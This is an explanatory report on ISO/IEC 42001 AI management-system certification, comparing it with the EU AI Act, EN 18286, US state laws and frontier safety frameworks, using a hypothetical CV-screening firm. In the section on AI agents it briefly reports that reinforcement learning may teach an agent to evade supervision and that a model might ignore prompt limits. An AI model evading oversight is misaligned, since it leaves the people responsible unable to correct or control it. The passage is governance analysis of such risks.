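| Certification body | ACM Cert Srl | Has an accreditor approved it for this standard? |
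| Decision | 20 April 2026 | Has the certificate expired? On the usual cycle it would run until April 2029. |

Readers can easily overlook that this certificate belongs to one legal entity, an Italian company. An EY client in another country would have to look for a different certificate.

ISO/IEC 42006 added a requirement that the certificate give the version of the statement of applicability. This is useful because two certificates with identical scopes can rest on very different sets of controls. But the certificate gives only the version, and a company has no duty to publish the statement itself, so a serious buyer should ask for a copy.

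The accreditation mark shows who accredited the certification body. A reference to ISO/IEC 17021-1 is no substitute, because a certification body can cite the standard without anyone having checked that it complies. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* recommends IAF CertSearch, a global database that includes only accredited certificates. A certification body must also disclose the status and scope of a client's certificate on request, although the client can sometimes have access restricted, such as for security reasons.

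Some certification bodies hold several accreditations. BSI (2024) announced in December 2024 that the Dutch accreditor had approved it for ISO/IEC 42001. Britain's accreditor followed in January 2026, according to the think tank CEPA, and BSI had added American accreditation by March. BSI's name alone doesn't show whether a certificate is accredited or by whom, so it is still worth checking for an accreditor's mark.

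Amazon Web Services (AWS) defines the scope of its certification by product. In November 2024, it announced accredited certification for four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Customers who use any other AWS service should check whether the current certificate lists it. Bedrock also offers models that other companies trained, and the certificate covers how AWS manages the service but not how those companies trained their models.

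AWS completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025, by its own account "with no findings". This is favorable evidence about the records that the auditors sampled. A company with a worse report could have kept it private, because certification bodies must treat audit results as confidential.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had received accredited certification from Schellman, an American certification body. On the normal cycle, its first surveillance audit would have been due by January 2026, and recertification will be due by about January 2028. The announcement doesn't show whether the certificate is still valid or whether its scope includes models released later. A reader needs the current certificate or an answer from Schellman to check either point.

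Google and Microsoft also hold certificates, and CEPA notes that these large companies have certified only parts of what they do. There is nothing improper about this, but the statement "Microsoft is certified to ISO/IEC 42001" is incomplete without specifying which parts the certificate covers.

AWS and Anthropic received their first certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. Their auditors may well have met its requirements anyway, and accreditors had begun to prepare before the final text was published. Accredia, for example, ran pilot projects. But the audit behind a 2024 certificate may not have met the minimums for audit time and auditor experience that now apply.

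### How many certificates are there?

The usual source for certificate totals is the ISO Survey, which counts valid certificates each year. According to Global STD's (2025) summary, the 2024 edition covers sixteen standards but not ISO/IEC 42001, so it gives no total for that standard's first full year.

The best alternative is CertSearch, which has monthly figures for each standard, with separate counts of certificates, sites and certified entities, according to IAF CertSearch's *Market Intelligence*. These counts can differ a lot because one certificate can cover many sites. In January 2025 the database held over 2.55 million certificates across all standards, from 2,335 certification bodies (IAF, 2025). More than 1.4 million of them were added within about a year, after new rules on uploading. A rising count in CertSearch can therefore reflect better reporting as well as more certification.

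The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which set up the database, closed on 1 January 2026, and a new organisation, Global ACI, has taken over its role. National registers also exist. ISMS-AC lists the organisations certified in Japan, and Italian certification bodies must send their data to Accredia. Adding up such lists would count some companies twice and miss others.

BSI, a certification body, reports that 26% of organisations it surveyed say they are taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. A company can take such steps for years without applying for an audit, so this figure is a poor guide to the number of certificates.

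### What does the certificate support?

Suppose our firm receives a certificate for the CV-screening program, and its marketing department wants to print "ISO-certified fair hiring" on the website. The certification body would have to object, because a client may not use its certificate to suggest that a product is certified. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

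The firm can say that it has a certified AI management system and name the standard and the certification body. The table shows how much a reader could conclude from this.

| Claim | Does the certificate support it? | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The firm had an AI management system that met the standard, within the scope, when the auditors visited | Yes, as far as their sample went | The full audit report |
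| The firm tests every release for fairness | Partly, because the auditors saw some of the releases | The complete release log |
| The program picks women at no less than 0.80 times the men's rate | Only indirectly | The test report, with its date, method and uncertainty |
| The program is lawful | No | A legal assessment of the program in each country |
| Fewer women miss out on interviews | No | Counts of interviews at the firm's clients, before and after |

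In the third row, the certificate is weak evidence that the program reached the ratio of 0.80, because that ratio is one of the firm's objectives and the auditors have to determine whether the firm met them. But a reader who sees only the certificate doesn't know that the objective exists. If the firm had chosen 0.65 instead, its certificate would have looked the same.

One objective of an audit is to determine whether the management system can ensure that the client meets its legal obligations. Auditors therefore check whether the client has a way of finding out what the law requires. A note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 adds that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

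Certifying that a particular AI system is fair would require more than ISO/IEC 42001. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides governance into laws, standards, standardised assessment procedures, tools and metrics, and certification. Certification comes last and confirms that a system meets set fairness criteria, so it depends on the earlier layers for the criteria and a way to test them. The paper places ISO/IEC 42001 in the second layer and finds that standardised assessment procedures are often missing. It also cites an Indian telecommunications standard with a procedure for rating and certifying the fairness of AI systems. A job applicant would learn more about the system from such a certificate than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but less about whether the firm will still be testing it next year.

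### Who pays the auditor?

Even the first row of the table depends on auditors reporting what they find. Our firm chose its certification body, pays it and can switch to another when the contract ends. An auditor who reports four major nonconformities may lose a client they would probably have kept by overlooking them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges that income from clients can threaten impartiality, but it permits the arrangement and includes rules meant to limit the risk.

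Many of the rules for certification bodies keep auditing separate from advice. A certification body may not offer consultancy on management systems or carry out internal audits for its certified clients. Someone who has advised a client should normally wait two years before auditing it. ISO/IEC 42006 extends the ban on consultancy to information security, data protection and risk management, and forbids auditors from recommending specific solutions. It also rules out internal audits offered under another name, such as "inspection".

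These rules deal with auditors who would be marking their own work. They do much less about auditors who want to keep a customer.

The best evidence on that problem comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial there with the state's pollution regulator. Certain plants had to submit an annual environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system with four changes:

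- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so no plant paid its auditor directly.
- Independent engineers measured again at a random sample of plants, covering about a fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, while independent measurements put the share at 59%.

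The reforms made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The second result is more impressive because it shows that honest auditing reduced pollution as well as false reports.

The trial tested the four changes mainly as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The accreditation system contains only some of them:

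| Change in Gujarat | Nearest equivalent for ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | None; the client chooses |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | None; the client pays, although minimum audit times limit competition through very short audits |
| Repeat measurements at random | Accreditors visit certification bodies and watch some audits |
| Pay for accuracy | None; an accreditor can suspend or withdraw accreditation for poor work |

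The third row is the closest match, but the amount of checking is very different. Before Accredia accredits a certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, it spends a day reviewing the body's documents and two to four days at the body's office, and watches the body carry out one audit. After that, Accredia visits the office at least once a year and normally watches one audit per accreditation cycle. It can do more if, for instance, it receives complaints or the body issues a lot of certificates.

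If a certification body carries out 300 audits in a cycle, Accredia's plan would have its assessors watch one of them, while Gujarat's rate would mean rechecking 60. The auditors also know when an assessor is present, and most people work more carefully when watched. In Gujarat, the auditors did not know which of their readings the engineers would check.

ISO/IEC 42001 auditors may be more reliable than Gujarat's were. A plant in Gujarat that failed its pollution audit risked a penalty from the regulator, so it had a strong reason to want a false report. A firm that fails a voluntary audit can usually fix the problem and carry on. Large certification bodies also have a reputation to protect, and some clients want to know what is wrong. However, ISO/IEC 42001 auditors have to judge matters such as whether a risk assessment is adequate, and a lenient judgement is harder to expose than a false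 smoke reading.

The weaker incentives also give the firm less reason to fix the problems an honest audit finds. Gujarat's regulator received the audit reports and could act on them, which is probably why honest reports led plants to clean up. The report on our firm goes to the firm and its certification body, and the accreditor may see it. The firm might lose its certificate over a bad report, but it can keep selling the program.

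Accreditors could adopt random rechecks without changing who pays. A second team could revisit a random tenth of certified organisations and review the same records. Two honest teams would sometimes disagree on matters of judgement, so it would make sense to start with checks that have a definite answer. For our firm, the second team could rerun the fairness test on the same 20,000 applications, which should take less than a day. If the ratio came out at 0.74 instead of 0.83, the firm and its auditors would both have to explain the difference.

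## Does conformity to ISO/IEC 42001 satisfy the law?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove that an AI system is lawful in the European Union, and the EU has commissioned its own standards for showing compliance. In the United States, a 2024 Colorado act could have helped a company defend itself if it followed a recognised framework, but the state has since replaced that act. The laws in California, New York and Illinois on the most powerful models do not require certification to ISO/IEC 42001.

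Suppose our firm starts selling its CV-screening program to employers in Germany. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use. Under the Act, the firm is the system's "provider" and carries most of the duties, while the employers are its "deployers".

### How does a standard gain legal effect?

The AI Act sets many of its requirements in general terms. Article 15, for instance, demands an appropriate level of accuracy and gives no percentage. EU product law has worked like this since 1985, with legislation setting the essential requirements and European standards supplying the technical detail. A standard that does this job is a harmonised standard. The European Commission described the route in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

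1. The Commission asks a recognised European standards body to write the standard. For AI it asked two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in 2023 and sent them an amended request in 2025.
2. Experts draft the text. CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee for AI, called JTC 21.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, where interested parties can comment, and then to a vote of the members of CEN and CENELEC.
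4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and against its own request.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a decision that cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the last step changes anyone's legal position. Under Article 40 of the Act, a provider that applies a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities start by assuming that it meets the requirements the standard covers. An authority can still show otherwise, and a provider can prove compliance in some other way without using the standard. But with the presumption, the authority would have to find out what is wrong with our firm's methods, instead of our firm having to persuade the authority that they are good enough.

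The European Parliament or a member state can also object that a cited standard falls short of the law, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in 2026, which added "EN" to the front of its name. National standards bodies must therefore give it the status of a national standard. However, adoption does not involve checking the standard against the AI Act or citing it in the Official Journal. A company that advertises "EN ISO/IEC 42001" therefore has the same management system as before and gets no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

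The Commission had already considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could be used to meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purposes of the two management systems, and ruled the standard unsuitable.

The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards suggests further problems. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Under ISO/IEC 42001, our firm could choose a pass mark of either 0.80 or 0.65, and the standard contains no tests. A harder item to satisfy is that requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. Any management-system standard would have difficulty meeting that condition, including one written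 for the AI Act, so the Commission presumably applies it with some flexibility.

### EN 18286, the standard written for Article 17

JTC 21 wrote another standard, EN 18286, because ISO/IEC 42001 was not adequate for the EU AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* gives its full name as "Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes". The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation worldwide, dates the adoption to 12 July. It also reports that the Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and that the standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

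EN 18286 addresses Article 17, which lists thirteen things that a provider's quality management system must include. Our firm already has many of them. The Act requires procedures for testing before, during and after development, procedures for managing data, a system for keeping records and a clear division of responsibilities. The files the firm built up for its ISO/IEC 42001 audit would be a good start on all of these.

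Other items on the list would be new to the firm. It needs a strategy for complying with the Act that covers how it will handle changes to the program, a plan for tracking how the program performs once it is on the market, and procedures for dealing with the authorities. It also needs a procedure for reporting serious incidents to them, normally within 15 days and sooner if someone has died. Under the Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a release that unlawfully screened out 3,000 women could well qualify. Under control A.8.4 of ISO/IEC 42001, the firm could have dealt with that release by emailing its clients.

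The presumption of conformity from EN 18286 covers the quality management system, not the program, so CEN-CENELEC's claim that the standard "changes everything" is too strong. Other articles of the Act deal with risk management (Article 9), training and test data (Article 10), human oversight (Article 14) and accuracy (Article 15), and EN 18286 leaves the detail to companion standards. The one on risk, CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still out for enquiry in May. So our firm could follow EN 18286 perfectly and still have to show by its own arguments that its data are good enough and its remaining risks acceptable.

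There is also some doubt about how far the presumption reaches. In its 2025 request to the standards bodies, the European Commission describes Article 40 as giving a presumption for Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17, although the same request asks for a standard on Article 17. The Commission evidently thinks a standard can give a presumption for that article, since it assessed ISO/IEC 42001 for that purpose. But a provider that wants to rely on EN 18286 should read the wording of the decision that cites it, and the annex that matches the standard's clauses to the law. A lawyer for a rejected applicant might raise this doubt when challenging the firm's paperwork.

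For most of the high-risk uses on the AI Act's list, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it conforms, and no outside auditor has to check it. For our firm, ISO/IEC 42001 certification therefore involves more outside checking before sale than the Act does. Buyers may still ask for a certificate, and some firms will want one for reassurance.

### Whose risk does each standard manage?

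Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation. The Commission's objection about the concept of risk supports this view. If they are right, a certified firm could protect itself while its program harmed other people.

The claim is wrong about what a firm has to examine. In its impact assessment, our firm estimated the women's losses at about 45,000 chances a year of reaching a recruiter. The firm would hardly have noticed those losses, and a standard concerned only with risk to the organisation would not have required it to calculate them.

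The claim is much stronger as a description of what the firm has to do next. The firm must consider the 45,000, but it sets its own criteria. With a pass mark of 0.65, it could have released the first version of the program, which scored 0.70.

Article 9 of the AI Act would make that release difficult to defend. It requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights through design as far as is technically feasible, and any remaining risk must be acceptable. The firm later raised the ratio to 0.83 by retraining the program, which shows that reducing the risk was feasible. An authority could therefore ask why the firm had sold the program at 0.70, and having met its own criterion would be a poor defence.

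The gap between the two approaches is still narrower than the Commission's language suggests. The Act has no minimum selection ratio either. The provider first judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the draft standard on risk management also lets providers set the acceptable level. But an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who disagrees can at most withhold a certificate, while a public authority acting under the Act can order the firm to correct or withdraw the program. Fines for breaching a provider's duties run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower for a small firm.

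| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Organisations that provide AI systems |
| Purpose | Responsible AI in pursuit of the organisation's objectives | The quality management system that Article 17 requires |
| Which risks count | Risks to the organisation's AI objectives, with their consequences for people | Under the Act it supports, risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
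| Who decides what is acceptable | The organisation | The provider, subject to the Act and to the authorities |
| Legal effect in the EU | None | A presumption of conformity, from its reported citation in October 2026 |

A firm can remove much of the difference itself. ISO/IEC 42001 allows it to write the test in Article 9 into its risk criteria, so that it releases nothing while a feasible design change would reduce the harm to applicants. The test would then be one of the firm's own requirements, and its auditors would have to check whether the firm follows it. A certificate wouldn't show that the firm had added the test, but the firm would be better prepared for the Act than one that had only bought both standards.

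The Act also gives applicants protections that ISO/IEC 42001 does not. Once the relevant duties apply, employers must tell applicants when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. An applicant significantly affected by such a decision can ask the employer to explain the system's role in it. This would partly fill the two gaps the firm found in its table of harms, which were the lack of notice to affected applicants and the lack of an appeal.

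### When do the high-risk duties apply?

The duties for uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, on 27 July, an amending regulation came into force that Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises as postponing the obligations for high-risk systems. The dates are now:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, a delay of sixteen months.
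- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and toys, a delay of twelve months.

Late standards were one of the reasons. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) states in its recitals that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities made compliance more of a burden than lawmakers had expected. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. It could have written its own technical rules, which the Act calls common specifications, but in February it was not planning to and was considering guidance to fill the gap.

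So applicants have to wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection, partly because experts had not finished the standards that companies could use to show compliance. Harmonised standards are optional, so providers could have complied without them. But a firm of forty people would have found it expensive to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means and defend its answer, so the delay is at least understandable.

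Some of the amendments matter to our firm before December 2027. The firm has never tested whether its program disadvantages people with disabilities. Testing would require data about applicants' health, which EU privacy law protects strictly. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data to find and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under safeguards. The regulation lets these providers start before their high-risk duties begin, and extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other systems. Employers that use the program could therefore also check their own decisions for such bias, if this is strictly necessary and they observe the same limits.

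Another amendment requires more than a process. It bans the sale of AI systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such images. A provider with a documented policy, a named person in charge and a record of annual reviews would have most of what an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor looks for, but it would probably still be breaking the law if users could readily produce the images.

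### Who writes the European standards?

If a cited standard can relieve a company of having to prove its case, it matters who wrote it. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a count of JTC 21's members. Euronews (2025) reported that 54 of the 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%, while 9% represented civil society. The members included four people each from Microsoft and IBM, two from Amazon and at least three from Google.

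The Commission gives a different figure, from a questionnaire that a task group within JTC 21 sent out in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission does not say how many experts answered.

Both claims could be true. On the campaigners' count, 65 of the 143 members (45%) came from neither companies nor consultancies. If the 24 consultants described themselves as independent, the share would rise to 62%. A consultant might be working for a software company or a consumer group, and outsiders cannot find out which, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. When participants use what they heard in meetings, the code of conduct forbids them to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

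Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It asked the Commission to make the experts' affiliations public, have consultants declare their clients, publish minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

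In its reply, the Commission accepted that it must disclose standards once it has cited them. EN 18286 should therefore be available to anyone who asks, although retailers sell it as a PDF. The Commission refused to do the same for drafts and minutes, arguing that they have no legal effect and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because this would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider.

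The last argument is a sound reason to include engineers from the industry, since a committee without them would probably write bad technical rules. But the Commission could have included them and still asked for a public list of who employs each expert.

In an annex to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC defended their rules, which keep working documents within participating organisations but let anyone interested comment on a finished draft in the public enquiry. They also pointed to JTC 21's website and to a newsletter on inclusiveness, which had about 500 subscribers. The European Trade Union Confederation coordinates the newsletter and chairs the committee's task group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for the standards on quality management and risk, including EN 18286. A large technology company therefore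 did not lead that group, whatever the balance among its members.

Money also limits who takes part. The EU gives ANEC, the European consumer body for standards, about €1.37 million a year, and the trade unions €366,000, for their work on standards of every kind. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC welcomed EN 18286 as a stronger safeguard for consumers against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. The environmental coalition ECOS seems mainly to monitor the work.

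The Commission had argued as though the 2024 judgment settled in its favour whether the public interest covers minutes and lists of participants. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman replied, fairly, that the court had never ruled on that question.

She closed the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the result two days later. She found no maladministration, according to the case summary, European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The headline of the announcement, European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), might suggest that the Commission had lost. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable. It reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. She encouraged the Commission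 to press the standards bodies for more openness and made a series of suggestions.

Suggestions are not binding, so for now a rejected applicant can obtain the finished standard but cannot find out who argued for a particular clause or who paid them. This secrecy matters more for EN 18286 than for ISO/IEC 42001, because a provider can rely on EN 18286 against an authority.

### Colorado's defence for users of recognised frameworks

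Colorado's 2024 act on AI went further than the EU in one respect: it gave ISO/IEC 42001 a role in the law itself. The act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company that the state's attorney general accused of a violation could defend itself by proving two things:

- It had discovered and cured the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review.
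- It otherwise complied with a recognised risk-management framework, such as NIST's or ISO/IEC 42001.

A certificate could have helped with only the second condition. Suppose our firm had customers in Denver. When its colleague from finance found the release that had gone out without a fairness test, the firm tested it and closed the loophole. If the release had turned out to discriminate, this response would have been close to what the defence was meant to reward. If a journalist had found the problem first, the firm could have held the same certificate and still had no defence.

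This seems a better use of the standard than simply exempting certified companies, because it rewards a firm for finding and stopping harm and treats the management system as supporting evidence. But a firm could cure a violation for future applicants while doing little for those it had already rejected.

No company was ever able to use the defence, because the legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026 and then replaced it before the main duties began. The replacement still focuses on automated decisions in areas such as employment, and requires that the people affected receive notices, explanations and a chance to have a human review the outcome. It appears to drop both the duty to run a risk-management programme and the framework defence. A vendor that still sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification as a legal defence in Colorado is probably relying on the 2024 text.

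### California, New York and Illinois

The other three state laws cover developers of the most powerful models. Our firm is far too small to be covered, but the company that rents it a language model might be.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. A developer could mention ISO/IEC 42001 or other standards here, but the law does not require conformity to any of them.

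A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The framework must also describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the law does not require an audit.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. Developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in The Paypers, a payments trade publication. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of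 large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

These reporting duties are much stricter than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, which requires a plan for communicating incidents but lets the organisation set the deadline. However, the duties cover only a few kinds of event. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes deaths or injuries that follow from theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. A hiring program in California that passes over women with career breaks would not have to be reported under SB 53, however many women it affected, but the same discrimination in Germany could count as a serious incident under the AI Act from December 2027.

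The usefulness of the Illinois audits will depend on what the auditors measure the developer against. If that is mainly the developer's own framework, the audits will share a weakness with ISO/IEC 42001 certification, because modest promises are easier to keep. But the developer has to publish its framework, so outsiders can see how modest its promises were, whereas our firm could keep its pass mark of 0.65 in a file that only its auditors read.

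## Does the standard reach AI agents and the most capable models?

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to AI systems of every kind, including AI agents and the most capable models. However, none of its controls is specific to agents, and no level of capability triggers an extra duty. Its effect in both cases depends on which risks the organisation identifies and how much risk it accepts.

An AI agent is a system that plans a series of steps and carries them out using other software, with little human involvement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists recruitment among the common uses and describes a typical agent that screens and ranks CVs, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails. If our firm turned its CV-screening program into such an agent, the agent could still pass over a good applicant, but it could also send her a rejection, cancel her interview or forward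 her file to the wrong client before any recruiter noticed.

### The case that general requirements are enough

Our firm would need a new risk assessment, because Clause 8.2 requires one when something significant changes, and an agent that sends emails is a significant change. The firm would have to identify the new risks, treat them, check that the treatment works and keep monitoring. If none of the 38 controls in Annex A fits, it has to find or write one that does. For example, it might decide that the agent may draft a rejection but only a recruiter may send it. The rule would then go into the statement of applicability, and auditors could check whether the firm follows it.

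Some certified management systems already cover agents. The scope of ServiceNow's certificate explicitly includes the agents in its AI products, and the title of Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* includes Agentforce, its agent product.

General wording also stays current for longer. ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, says in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that a traditional standard often takes 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, which is too slow for agents. A list of agent controls written in 2023 would probably need replacing by now, but the duty to assess new risks still applies. Nannini and colleagues point out that EU lawmakers similarly chose not to define an agent in the AI Act, so that the law would not have to change whenever the technology does.

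### The case that they are not

All of this depends on the firm noticing the risk. Annex C mentions the level of automation as a source of risk, but that annex is not binding. None of the 38 controls requires an organisation to limit what an agent can do, have a way to stop it, or test how it behaves alongside other agents, so a firm that has never considered these risks may not realise that anything is missing.

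A firm that does notice can still set a loose limit on errors. Ours might accept one mishandled application in 200. The agent processes about 500,000 applications from women a year, so that rate would mean 2,500 mishandled applications from women alone.

The standard has no capability threshold, which matters more for the largest developers. The same clauses apply to a dentist's booking program and to a model that can break into a company's network. A sensible developer would treat the two differently, but the standard lets the developer decide how.

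Galdon Clavell and colleagues found no match between their agent category and ISO/IEC 42001. They attribute this to agents coming into general use within about eighteen months, while laws and standards take years. They say that an assessment of an agent against ISO/IEC 42001 "will be partial" and recommend adding a document written for agents. They suggest AIUC-1, the certification scheme for agents; a list of the ten main security risks from OWASP, a software-security group; and a profile for agents from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

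The missing match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Eticas summary of Annex A leaves out A.6, which contains the controls on testing, monitoring and event logs. All three would apply to our firm's agent. The paper's explanation about timing, that only frameworks from 2025 or later cover agents directly, also has an exception, since its own table shows a close match for agents in AIR 2024. Still, none of the 38 controls is written for agents, so the conclusion holds even if the table is poor support for it. Dhiman also concludes that the standard's general controls address agents only partially, though he does not test this on a real system.

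Nannini and colleagues are more specific about what is difficult. They identify four problems, which our firm's recruitment agent would raise in some form:

- **Permissions.** The limits on what an agent can do should sit outside the language model. If the agent must never delete an applicant's file, the database should refuse the command, because the model might ignore an instruction in its prompt.
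- **Human oversight.** Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, may teach an agent to evade supervision.
- **Transparency.** One action can pass through several companies' software, so an applicant may not be able to find out whose system rejected her.
- **Drift.** An agent's behaviour can change while it is in use, perhaps so much that the law treats it as a substantially modified system.

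These problems arise under EU law and the draft European standards, so they are only indirect evidence about ISO/IEC 42001. The drafts are somewhat more specific, however. The draft on risk management requires providers to take a system's autonomy and adaptiveness into account.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 does not exclude such an agent. Our firm could record the drift as a risk and have a manager accept it, although an auditor might ask how the firm monitors behaviour it cannot trace.

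Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Our firm could adopt this inventory as a control of its own. It would take a few days and would probably show that the agent has access to more than it needs.

### Is a revision on the way?

By September 2025, AI agents were barely on the agenda of SC 42, the subcommittee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 61 active projects. New areas of work include reporting AI incidents and addressing the risks of generative AI, and extensions of existing work include guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001.

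Agents appear only in the working groups' longer plans. The data group listed data management for agents as a topic for the next 12 months, and the applications group planned to identify possible projects on agents within 36 months. Another group put a "potential AGI related topic" at five years or more, which looks like a long time to wait. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

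The working group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 planned to assess within 36 months whether to revise its existing standards. If it took until September 2028 to decide on a revision, which then took the usual 18 to 36 months, the new edition would appear in 2030 or 2031. The committee could move faster, and non-binding implementation guidance could cover agents sooner. The European edition listed by ISO/IEC (2026) has the same text as the 2023 edition, so it is not a revision.

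### What do frontier safety frameworks and the EU code add?

Several developers of the most capable models publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe in advance the abilities that would make a model too dangerous for the developer's existing safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification, it described the policy as part of the existing safety work that the certification built on.

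A capability threshold might be the ability to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and better protection against its theft. A framework can also set out when the developer will hold a model back, for example until those safeguards are ready.

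This is much more specific than ISO/IEC 42001, but the developer still writes the thresholds and can change them. If the framework is published, outsiders can at least see any changes.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes these commitments more uniform. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk". According to Nannini and colleagues, these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and any others that the European Commission designates.

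A developer that signs the chapter must assess four risks in particular: loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must define levels of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable. If a model's risks are not acceptable, the developer must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps developers meet binding duties in the AI Act.

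| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Developers' own frontier frameworks | Safety chapter of the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Any AI system within the organisation's scope | The developer's most capable models | Models with systemic risk |
| Capability thresholds | None | The developer sets them | The developer sets them within a common method |
| Required safeguards | The controls that the organisation finds necessary | Stronger safeguards at each threshold | Safeguards that bring the systemic risks to an acceptable level |
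| When to hold back a model | When it fails the organisation's own requirements for deployment | When the framework says so | When the developer cannot show that the risks are acceptable |
| Who checks | A certification body, if the organisation wants a certificate | Depends on the developer | The Commission's AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model |

The code would affect our firm only indirectly. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model's developer has legal duties for the model, and our firm has separate legal duties for the agent. Our firm is therefore responsible for giving its agent access to every client's mailbox, even if the model works as intended.

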